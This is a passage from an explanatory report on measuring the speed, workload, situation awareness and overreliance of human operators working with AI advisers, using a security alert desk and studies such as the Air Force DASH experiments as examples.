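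The AI alone scored 87 per cent in that trial. When an adviser is that good, clinicians who stick to their own first answer often reject a better one. The forcing studies mostly measured what happens when the AI is wrong, whereas the trial measured the total effect over all cases. A designer needs both kinds of result, because a design that stops operators from accepting wrong advice can also lead them to reject correct advice.

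Zhang and Reicherts describe a similar trade-off in choosing investments. People built slightly better diversified portfolios, with fewer trades, when an AI commented on their own plans than when it recommended investments. But the recommendations gave people more new ideas, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. People found comments hard to use once they had settled on a plan. Zhang and Reicherts suggest giving support while the person has only a rough idea. For the analyst, that could mean recording "theft", "travel" or "can't tell" rather than writing a full case for one of them.

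The "can't tell" option matters because advice seems to discourage people from admitting uncertainty. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7 per cent, although it made people more willing to override the advice. An analyst who records "can't tell" before seeing the rating "probable theft, 80 per cent" has a reason to ring the clerk, which they might not have had if they had seen the rating first.

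Recording the operator's answer first also gives the company human judgments made without the AI's rating, which it can use to measure overreliance. These judgments still depend on the records the AI collected, so they aren't fully independent.

### What analysts asked for in a live operations centre

None of these experiments took place in a security operations centre, where analysts watch networks around the clock. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined how 45 analysts at the cybersecurity firm eSentire used OpenAI's GPT-4 during real investigations. The analysts volunteered and could ask it anything. They submitted 3,090 usable queries between May 2023 and March 2024.

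About 31 per cent of the queries were about computer commands, usually what a command did. Another 22 per cent were requests to write or edit text, and 11 per cent were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 per cent of queries. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence they can use to decide for themselves. They recommend that investigation tools show log excerpts and command traces by default and leave out labels such as "malicious".

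This recommendation fits the case for showing evidence first, but the study supports it only weakly. GPT-4 had no access to the firm's internal systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. It therefore often had little basis for a verdict, which may be why analysts refrained from asking for one. When asked what a command did, it also commonly inferred the intent, pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst could therefore be anchored by advice they had not asked for.

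Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not measure speed or accuracy. It covers only one firm and one model that is now old. One analyst submitted around 600 of the queries, but excluding that person's queries did not change which tasks were most common. *AI cybersecurity study*, a statement from CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, describes a planned follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts.

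*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners. Most rejected language models for core security decisions such as detection and incident analysis, but most valued them for repetitive work such as reporting. These findings agree with the eSentire queries, but both studies concern what analysts want. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) comes closer to testing the output, in a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or introduced errors, while those written jointly with analysts could reduce effort and read better. The errors and omissions are a reason to keep the original records within reach, whichever order the company chooses.

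### A rule for choosing

The order in which to show the evidence and the advice depends first on how much time the operator has. If the operator can't read the evidence before the action takes effect, the system can show the advice alone, and people have to exercise their judgment beforehand by setting conditions, as in White's predict-act systems. If the operator has a few more seconds, it is worth adding a reason they can check at a glance.

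If operators have time to read the evidence, they should normally see it before the AI's advice, since this order gives them nothing extra to read. But if the AI has proved clearly better than the operators on the same kind of case, showing its answer first may give better results, as it did for the clinicians on final diagnoses and next steps.

Whether to require a recorded judgment as well depends on the cost of an error:

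net gain per cycle = (*e* × *d* × *C*) − *t* − *r*

Here *e* is the share of the AI's advice that is wrong, *d* is how much recording a judgment lowers the chance of accepting wrong advice, and *C* is the loss from accepting it. *t* is the extra time, and *r* is the average loss from any additional rejections of right advice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of the advice is wrong, recording a judgment lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points, and *t* is 11 seconds. Wrongly blocking the clerk's account wastes 15 minutes, so the expected saving is less than 4 seconds per decision, which is less than the 11 seconds added. Wrongly isolating the payroll server wastes 200 hours, so the expected saving is 48 minutes. That saving disappears if the analyst also rejects correct advice in one more case in 100 and each rejection wastes about 80 hours. The company has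 to measure *d* and *r* at its own desk because it can't take them from the experiments on meals and Mars landings.

Over many cycles, small delays add up and attention may decline. Zhang and Reicherts report that people became more overreliant on an AI that gave complete recommendations, even when they used it only in short sessions spread over a longer period. This is a reason to have operators record a judgment on some alerts throughout the shift, even where doing so for every alert would take too long.

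In the invented shift, reading the facts, the ratings and the occasional extra entries takes 464 of the 480 minutes. If the operator also recorded a judgment on all 200 alerts before seeing the AI's rating, the total would be about 501 minutes. If 30 alerts involve the payroll server, recording a judgment on only those takes 5.5 minutes. The remaining 10.5 minutes would cover another 57 alerts chosen at random, but that would leave no time for a burst of alerts. The software should pick the 30 by the machine involved, not by the AI's rating. If it asked for a judgment first only on high-rated alerts, the request would reveal the rating.

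## Measure the speed and quality of decisions in normal operation

While the AI works as intended, the company has to find out whether the new division of work produces better decisions than the old one. The percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure on an alert desk. In the invented shift, 20 of the 200 alerts are real intrusions, so an AI that closed every alert would be right 90 per cent of the time and miss every intruder. The company should count intrusions whose alerts were closed or never opened separately from harmless alerts that led to a block or an isolation.

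Missed intrusions are hard to count because nobody noticed them. Suppose the AI closes 150 alerts per shift, and the analyst audits a random 15 of them and finds no intrusions in 20 shifts. After these 300 clean audits, the company can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the closures were wrong, provided the audits are reliable. But the AI closed 3,000 alerts in that time, so up to about 30 intrusions could still be among them. Testers can also plant harmless imitation intrusions and count how many get through, but they can only plant attacks they have thought of.

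The time per cycle should run from the event to the moment the action takes effect. An AI that writes its assessment in 5 seconds does little to shorten the cycle if the alert then waits 40 minutes for the analyst. The company should report how long the slowest 5 per cent of alerts took as well as the average, because an average hides the longest delays, which help an intruder most.

### Workload and the NASA-TLX

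Operators can keep up their speed and accuracy for a while by working harder, so designers also need to measure workload. The usual tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. A higher number is worse on every scale, including performance, where 0 means perfect and 100 means failure.

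In the full version, the operator also picks which aspect in each of the 15 possible pairs of the six aspects contributed more to the workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times the operator picks it. The ratings and weights below are invented.

| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
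| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The products add up to 990, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 66. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives about 52. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

The questionnaire records the operator's opinion afterwards, and one score for a whole shift can hide a burst of alerts between two quiet hours. The analyst could ask the operator to fill it in once after a burst and once after a quiet period. There is no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe, so the designer should compare scores between designs. The designer should also look at the six separate ratings, because an AI can lower time pressure and raise frustration without changing the total.

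### Consent and veto with four drones

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy, stress and workload under four ways of dividing the same work. Each of 41 participants completed four simulated five-minute missions with four drones, which flew themselves and photographed possible targets. Each target had to be classified as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant chose the safest route for a supply convoy.

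In the manual condition, the person classified every target. Under "advice", the drone suggested a classification, and under "consent" it selected one that the person had to confirm or change. Under "veto", the drone recorded its own classification, which the person could change afterwards. The veto condition corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the drone didn't wait for an objection.

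| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto did significantly better than manual and advice on the first three measures, and did not differ significantly from each other. Advice did not measurably reduce people's work, apparently because they still had to study each picture.

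Veto gave people a more accurate map than advice did, yet two people chose a wrong route under veto and none did under advice. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that advice and consent keep people involved enough to make good decisions, but there were too few errors to support this well. Even the largest gap, four wrong routes against none, would arise by chance about one time in eight. Their better evidence for consent is that participants corrected fewer of the drones' mislabelled targets under veto.

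The experiment also had no condition in which a person worked entirely alone, because the drones found targets even in the manual condition. Rebensky and colleagues didn't report a score for the drones alone, but they programmed them to miss two targets and give two wrong labels per mission. The paper gives the number of targets as both 24 and 26, so a rough estimate is that the drones alone would have been right 83 to 85 per cent of the time. People working by consent probably improved on that, but the published comparison doesn't test it.

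### The human alone, the AI alone, and both together

A designer needs all three scores to know whether the combination is worth having. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the AI passes on 95 per cent of intrusions and the analyst recognizes 90 per cent of those they see. Suppose too that the analyst wrongly acts on 10 per cent of harmless alerts. The AI working alone acts on all 50 alerts it doesn't rate as low-risk. The table leaves out the few intrusions that audits might find.

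| Invented shift | Analyst alone | AI alone | AI closes low-risk alerts, analyst decides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions caught, out of 20 | 10.8 | 19 | 17.1 |
| Harmless alerts acted on | 10.8 | 31 | 3.1 |
| Analyst's time | 480 minutes | None | 260 minutes |

The combination of analyst and AI looks much better than the analyst alone. Compared with the AI alone, it prevents about 28 wrong actions but misses about two more intrusions. If each wrong action blocks an account and wastes 15 minutes, the analyst spends more than 4 hours to save other people 7 hours, and about two more intruders get through, so the AI would do better alone. If each wrong action isolated the payroll server and wasted 200 hours, the analyst would save about 5,600 hours and should clearly stay involved.

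Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, recommend measuring the expected costs of different errors, because a person who does worse than the AI on average may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very costly mistakes. They also accept that comparing the human-AI combination with the human alone is reasonable where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation.

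Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported the three scores. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both on average when the human was better alone, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

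In one set of experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

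That meta-analysis is now partly out of date, because most of its experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23 alone. The follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and an almost entirely different set of studies, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is similar, in that combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so more than 90 per cent can't show whether people would have done better to leave the task to the AI.

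Experiments in which the human and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. This supports allocating by step, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the better results. The analysis also relied on AI agents to select the papers and extract the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

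Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain mathematically why beating both is so difficult. They compare three answers in each case: the human's own, the AI's and the final one. Suppose the final answer is always the shared one when the human and the AI agree. Then only disagreements matter, and their definitions lead to two conditions:

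- The combination beats the AI if the human's right answer replaces a wrong AI answer more often than the human's wrong answer replaces a right one.
- The combination beats the human if the AI's right answer replaces a wrong human answer more often than the AI's wrong answer replaces a right one.

Suppose the analyst and the AI assess the same 200 alerts. Both are right on 150 and both are wrong on 6. Only the analyst is right on another 20, and the analyst keeps the right answer in 14 of them. Only the AI is right on the remaining 24, and the analyst accepts its answer in 15 of them. The analyst alone gets 170 right, the AI alone 174, and the two together 179. If the analyst had kept the right answer in only 8 of the 20 cases, the two together would have got 173 right, which is better than the analyst alone but worse than the AI alone.

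Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical cases and described a "dominance trap", in which an AI that is much better than the human discourages the human from correcting it. The judgments that the analyst records before seeing the AI's rating can reveal this trap.

### Score the whole sequence

Averaging accuracy over single decisions assumes that an analyst's earlier decisions don't affect which alerts arrive later. In a hypothetical example, two analysts each judge 85 of 100 unrelated alerts correctly, and an intruder logs in during each shift. The first analyst recognizes the intruder's login and blocks the account, which ends the intrusion and brings the total to 86 correct decisions out of 101, or 85.1 per cent. The second wrongly closes the login alert, then correctly recognizes the nine increasingly obvious alerts that follow as the intruder spreads through the network, for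 a total of 94 out of 110, or 85.5 per cent. The second analyst therefore has a higher average despite a much worse outcome.

The company should therefore also score whole incidents and shifts. Measures could include the time from the first intrusion to its containment, the number of machines the intruder reached, and the staff hours lost, including those lost to wrong blocks. This takes more data, because a shift with 200 alerts counts as only one observation.

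To get these scores, the company needs a simulated network that responds to each action, or an exercise in which colleagues play the intruder. Recorded cases can't provide the scores because a record shows only what happened after the choice someone made. It doesn't show what the intruder would have done after a different choice.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) scored whole sequences in this way and compared all three baselines. They recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games in which a wildfire spread across a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, then the fire spread at random to neighbouring tiles. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end, so a poor early choice could leave the player worse off for the rest of the game.

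An AI trained on the game rated every burning tile, and the player could choose only from tiles rated close to the best. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how close. Near 0, the player could choose only the AI's top-rated tile, and at 1, any burning tile. Players did best at a setting of about 0.1, where they did 29.65 per cent better than players choosing freely and 2.31 per cent better than the AI alone, measured by a total that counts the tiles that caught fire.

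In this arrangement, the AI removes the options it rates as poor and the player chooses among the rest. Players therefore don't have to work out when to trust the AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues suspect weaker performers do badly. The gain over the AI was small, and 2.31 per cent is probably a little too high because Straitouri and colleagues chose the best setting using the same games in which they measured its advantage. They also describe the task as a toy game.

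On the alert desk, the AI might offer the analyst "suspend the session" and "ring the clerk" but leave out "isolate the server" in the one case that calls for it. Players in the experiment couldn't choose an excluded action. A company using this approach would want to let the analyst open the full list, and would then have to test whether the benefit remained.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

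The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each, software teams, mostly from companies, tested AI tools for one part of a battle manager's work. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the first experiment covered working out which actions against a target are possible, permissible and desirable, the second covered matching weapons to targets, and the third covered producing whole plans.

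DASH 2 compared human-only teams with teams that had AI. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force estimated that the algorithm took eight seconds to produce ten plans and that operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all the algorithm's plans were viable. He gave the example of it choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud over the target.

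By Claude's times, the machine was 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said it was 16 times as fast, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). The two men may have timed different parts of the cycle, but neither account specifies which part was timed.

The Department of War reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. That is about 300 solutions per problem. If a person needed 10 seconds to judge each one (an invented figure), checking them all would take 50 minutes per problem. A tool that ranks its solutions well can reduce this work, but the time per cycle should still include the person's checking.

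The Air Force reported on DVIDS, the US military's media service, that AI tools at DASH 3 in September 2025 produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It also reported that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the people's plans.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account names the judges, gives their criteria or establishes that they didn't know which plans came from a machine. Both accounts also omit the number of plans, so the uncertainty in the best tool's 97 per cent rate is unknown. As hypothetical examples, 32 viable plans out of 33 and 291 out of 300 both round to 97 per cent, but the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to almost 100 per cent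 in the first case and from about 94 to 99 per cent in the second.

The study also compares the best tool with people's overall result, without giving scores for the other tools. The people had one hour to solve unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress, using unclassified substitutes for the data they normally work with. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the developers of the best tool had reformatted all of its data and text for the software, and the "under a minute" doesn't include the time that took.

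Operators worked with the tools in DASH 3. One of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But the published figures compare machine plans with human plans and include no score for plans that people finished with the AI's help. The Air Force says humans will make the final decisions, so the figures don't measure the arrangement it intends to use.

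The figures also don't cover how long people took to check and choose a plan, how hard they had to work, or what would have happened if they had carried it out. Breaking Defense reports that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. A viable plan can still lead to a bad position three decisions later. Staff added weather effects to the scenario by hand, so the result is weak evidence of whether the tools could now handle the problem Claude had described. Measuring how reliably crews reject wrong plans, and how they manage when a tool fails, would require separate tests.

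Public reports on later experiments have not filled these gaps. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force observed faster decisions and better human-machine teaming in another battle management experiment. Researchers collected workload data at a later DASH, but Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* gives no figures. A stronger test would give comparable problems to crews without the tool, to the tool alone and to crews using it. Judges would rate the plans without knowing their source, and a simulation would run the chosen plans to the end.

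## Measure situation awareness

An operator can make the right decision without understanding the situation if the AI's advice happens to be right. To measure awareness separately from performance, researchers ask operators questions with right and wrong answers, have them rate their own awareness, or record signals such as eye movements.

### SAGAT: stop the task and ask

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, normally requires a simulation. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict and blanks the screens. The operator answers questions about the situation as it was just before the freeze, then the simulation resumes. The experimenter scores each answer against the simulation's records or the answers of experts who know the whole situation.

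The questions come from a goal-directed task analysis and cover all three levels of situation awareness. On the hypothetical alert desk, "Which connections does the payroll server have open?" tests perception, "Which of these alerts belong to one intrusion?" tests understanding, and "Which server could the intruder reach next?" tests projection.

Under published guidance, the first freeze should come at least 3 minutes into a run, and later ones should come at random, 3 to 6 minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than 2 minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Experiments often depart from this guidance. Bowers and colleagues asked their questions every minute during four-minute rounds, so participants could have learned when to memorize the aircraft's positions.

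*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) compares augmented-reality and mobile interfaces for working with a robot. The experimenters froze the task at three planned points, including one when a remote-controlled car and the robot crossed paths. Planned freezes ensure that there is something to notice, but they reveal little about awareness during the rest of the task.

SAGAT interrupts the work and may change what it measures. Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in 1995 that the questions can act as memory cues. An analyst who has just answered a question about the backup server may watch it more closely afterwards. The method also depends on asking the right questions. It is unsuitable for a live alert desk because an intruder would carry on while the screens were blank.

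### SPAM: ask while the work continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the screens stay visible. The operator learns that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers. The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it took. The idea is that operators don't need to remember everything if they know where to find it. An analyst who knows which services depend on the payroll server might answer in 2 seconds, while one who has to search might take 15 (invented figures).

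Answering questions adds to the operator's work. An operator who is too busy can postpone a question, so the method may miss the moments when awareness is worst. A slow answer can also mean a high workload rather than poor awareness. If an analyst can read the answer from an AI summary, a fast, correct answer shows only that the analyst found the summary.

### Endsley's comparison and its critics

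Endsley compared the two methods in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). She counted a method as sensitive in a study if it detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the method was sensitive | 85.5% of 152 | 64% |
| Studies in which it harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

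SAGAT's sensitivity rose to 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended. Endsley also found no support for the criticism that SAGAT mainly tests working memory. These results favour SAGAT, but Endsley invented it, and the questions in published studies may be better than those a company would write for itself.

Her evidence that awareness predicts performance is weaker. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that she gave a paper the top score if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was significant. She then averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations. Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the papers using all 241 reported correlations, about half of which her method would have excluded. The average correlation fell from 0.46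 to 0.29.

The scoring rule made good results likely. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, each test has a 41 per cent chance of being significant. The chance that at least one of three independent tests is significant is then 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent. Even with no true correlation, that chance is about 14 per cent.

A correlation of 0.29 means awareness scores account for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 21 per cent for 0.46. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because ten of the papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as independent. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate association with performance. The critique by Bakdash and colleagues doesn't cover the sensitivity figures, so SAGAT still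 seems the better choice for a simulated exercise.

Better awareness doesn't always improve results. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes a SAGAT study in which pilots had better awareness in a new fighter aircraft but performed below expectations on their missions. The pilots had not fully adapted their tactics to use this awareness, and the performance measures didn't suit combat. A company that measures only awareness could adopt a display that informs analysts without improving their decisions.

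### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate ten aspects of the situation from 1 to 7 after the task. Three concern the demands on attention (*D*), such as how complex and changeable the situation was. Four concern the attention the operator had available (*S*), including concentration and spare capacity. The last three concern understanding (*U*): how much information there was, how good it was and how familiar the situation was. The score combines the three sums:

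SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

This formula can mislead a company that is introducing an AI. Suppose an analyst working alone reports *U* = 14, *D* = 17 and *S* = 20, for a score of 17. With the AI, the work is less demanding, and the analyst reports *U* = 13, *D* = 10 and *S* = 20, for a score of 23. The score rises by 6 points even though the analyst reports understanding slightly less.

SART doesn't interrupt the task, and a company can use it after a live shift. But operators can't report what they failed to notice, and the outcome can influence their ratings. An analyst who has just learned that an intruder got through will probably rate their own awareness lower than an equally aware analyst who was lucky. In a separate review in 2020, Endsley found that most studies showed no significant correlation between SART ratings and scores on factual questions. She argued that self-ratings reflect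 confidence and workload instead.

Wattearachchi and colleagues found a correlation between SART and SAGAT scores among 31 people guiding a simulated robot swarm, so the two measures can agree. Confidence is also worth measuring separately, because an analyst who is sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to check it. The experimenter can ask how sure the analyst is of each SAGAT answer.

### Eye movements and other physiological signals

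Eye trackers record where operators look, for how long and in what order. Eye tracking barely interrupts the work, but it mostly measures what operators perceive. An analyst can look at a "log missing" warning without realizing what it means for the case. Lighting, workload and emotion also affect the measurements.

*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviews how well physiological signals match direct measures. Ten of the eye-tracking studies it covers used SAGAT or a variant, and only four of those found a significant correlation between its scores and at least one eye measure.

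Combining several signals may work better. Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) tested this in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* with 31 people aged 20 to 38. In a 24-minute flight simulation, participants monitored dials, took over from a failing autopilot, answered radio calls and managed fuel. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no questions drawn from a bank of 91. Six kinds of sensor recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance.

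The table gives prediction accuracy on data the model had not seen, measured as *Q*². A value of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 means the predictions were no better than always guessing the average score.

| Model | Perception | Understanding | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using features from all sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate models for six sensors, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
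| Separate models for EEG and eye tracking, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The signals carry some information about awareness. When the researchers scrambled the awareness scores and refitted the first two kinds of model 50 times, none of the scrambled versions did as well as the originals. But even a *Q*² of 0.48 reduces the typical error by only about 28 per cent compared with guessing the average score. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

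Their test was also easier than predicting the awareness of a new operator. The data used to fit each model included other trials from the same people, and each score was an average over three consecutive freezes, so neighbouring scores shared some answers. Scrambling breaks both connections, so the comparison can't show how much these connections helped. For now, an alert desk could use eye tracking to check whether analysts look at a warning, but not to judge how much they understand.

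### An invented exercise with 54 questions

Suppose the invented company uses SAGAT in two comparable simulated runs, with colleagues playing the intruder. In one run, the analyst works alone. In the other, the AI observes and orients by collecting and assessing the records. Each run has 6 freezes with 9 questions each, slightly fewer than the guidance recommends. Each freeze includes three questions on each level of situation awareness, for a total of 18 per level in each run. All the scores are invented.

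| Level | Analyst alone | With AI observing and orienting |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Understanding | 13 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Projection | 10 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Total | 38 of 54 (70%) | 31 of 54 (57%) |

Six of the seven lost answers concern perception, but the total alone would suggest a general loss of awareness. This is why the guidance advises against combining the levels into one score. The result is also uncertain, because a gap in perception as large as 15 against 9 would arise by chance about one time in 13 even if every answer were independent. Answers from one person at the same freeze are not independent, so the company should test several analysts, with half of them using the AI in the first run.

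If the 18 questions were yes-or-no, an analyst who knew nothing would get about 9 right by guessing. Participants in the physiological study averaged 4.87 out of 6 at each level, which is what people would score on yes-or-no questions if they knew 62 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest. Guesses are much less likely to succeed on open questions, but these take longer to answer and score.

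Whether the drop in perception is harmful depends on which questions the analyst got wrong. The alert desk originally listed four perception needs. The AI now tracks two of them, the account's detailed activity and other open alerts, while the analyst still needs to know the machine's open connections and who on the senior team is free. Suppose 10 of the 18 perception questions concern what the AI tracks and 8 concern what the analyst still needs to know. The same score of 9 could then result from very different mixes of wrong answers.

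| Perception questions | Analyst alone | With AI: sensible delegation | With AI: harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on facts the AI now tracks | 8 right | 2 right | 7 right |
| 8 on facts the analyst still needs | 7 right | 7 right | 2 right |
| Total | 15 right | 9 right | 9 right |

The analyst may have stopped memorizing details that the AI now collects, which is sensible and what the company intended. It is harmful, however, if the analyst could approve isolating a server without knowing that a salary transfer is in progress.

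### Rebuild the questions after the allocation

The company therefore has to base the questions on what analysts still need to know after the allocation and on the new information needs the AI creates. Analysts would lose points on the old questions for delegating. Those questions also wouldn't reveal that an analyst who knows every open connection hasn't noticed that the backup server's logs stopped at midnight.

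New questions for the first design might include "Which records are missing from the AI's assessment?" for perception, "What evidence supports its rating?" for understanding, and "Which kind of alert is it likely to get wrong next?" for projection. The experimenter can check the last answer against prepared alerts for which the AI's errors are known.

Suppose the company replaces the 10 questions on delegated facts with 10 new ones about the AI's records, and the analyst answers 4 of them correctly. With 7 correct answers on the 8 retained questions, the perception score is now 11 of 18. This score should not be compared with the unaided 15, because the questions differ. Only the 8 retained questions allow a direct comparison, and the analyst got 7 of them right both times. The 4 out of 10 on the new questions shows where the display or training needs work. The company should keep the delegated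 questions as a separate score, since they show how much an analyst would have to find out after a failure.

An analyst who scores 12 out of 18 on understanding may have worked out the answers or may be repeating the AI's summary, so some freezes should come when the AI's assessment is wrong. If the analyst gives the same wrong answers as the AI at those freezes, the earlier correct answers are weak evidence of understanding.

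### Shared awareness between a person and an AI

Researchers apply the term "situation awareness" to machines and to mixed teams (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*). *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) warns that measuring it in teams of humans and AI requires more complex models than measuring it in one person. *Shared situation awareness* is the part of situation awareness that the human and the AI both need and both have. If only the AI needs to know which server holds the login records, it doesn't lower the team's score when the analyst doesn't know.

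To score situation awareness, the experimenter asks the operator and the AI the same questions at each freeze and compares both sets of answers with the truth. With some software, the experimenter can read the AI's answer from its stored data. A language model can answer in words, but the experimenter should also check that answer against what the model does.

At each freeze in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, three of the six questions were about the robot and three were about the environment. The questions about the robot measure what the person knows about it, but a score for shared awareness also needs data on how the robot represents the situation.

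Suppose the analyst and the AI each answer 24 questions that matter to both, with these invented results:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 14 |
| Only the analyst right | 2 |
| Only the AI right | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1 |

They agree on 18 of the 24 questions (75 per cent), but both are correct on only 14 (58 per cent). On the other four, they give the same wrong answer. For example, both may believe that a thief is using the payroll clerk's account when it is actually the clerk, working from a hotel in Lisbon.

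Agreement can rise as the analyst's awareness gets worse, so a company that rewarded agreement could mistake the decline for an improvement. If the analyst replaces the two answers that only they had right with the AI's wrong ones, agreement rises to 20 of 24, or 83 per cent. The number of shared correct answers stays at 14, while the analyst's score falls from 16 to 14.

The experimenter can also ask the analyst, "What is the AI's explanation for this alert?" and compare the answer with the AI's actual assessment. An analyst who knows that the AI has flagged possible theft, but disagrees because the clerk has just called from Lisbon, understands both the situation and the AI's assessment. That analyst would score lower on a simple measure of agreement with the AI than one who accepted the AI's mistake.

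## Measure overreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, so the company can measure it only on cases where somebody knows the right answer. As in the lost-awareness example, the test is whether the analyst's answers match the truth. Asking analysts how much they trust the AI is easier, but it measures their reported trust rather than whether they accept wrong output.

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the AI will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Reliance* is what the person does. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that either can occur alone. An analyst who distrusts the AI may still approve its blocks because 30 alerts are waiting, and one who trusts it may reject a rating because the clerk just called from Lisbon.

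*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings therefore accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Neither measure shows whether people relied on the AI too much, because those who often followed its recommendations may have been following good ones.

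### Two ratios and 200 test cases

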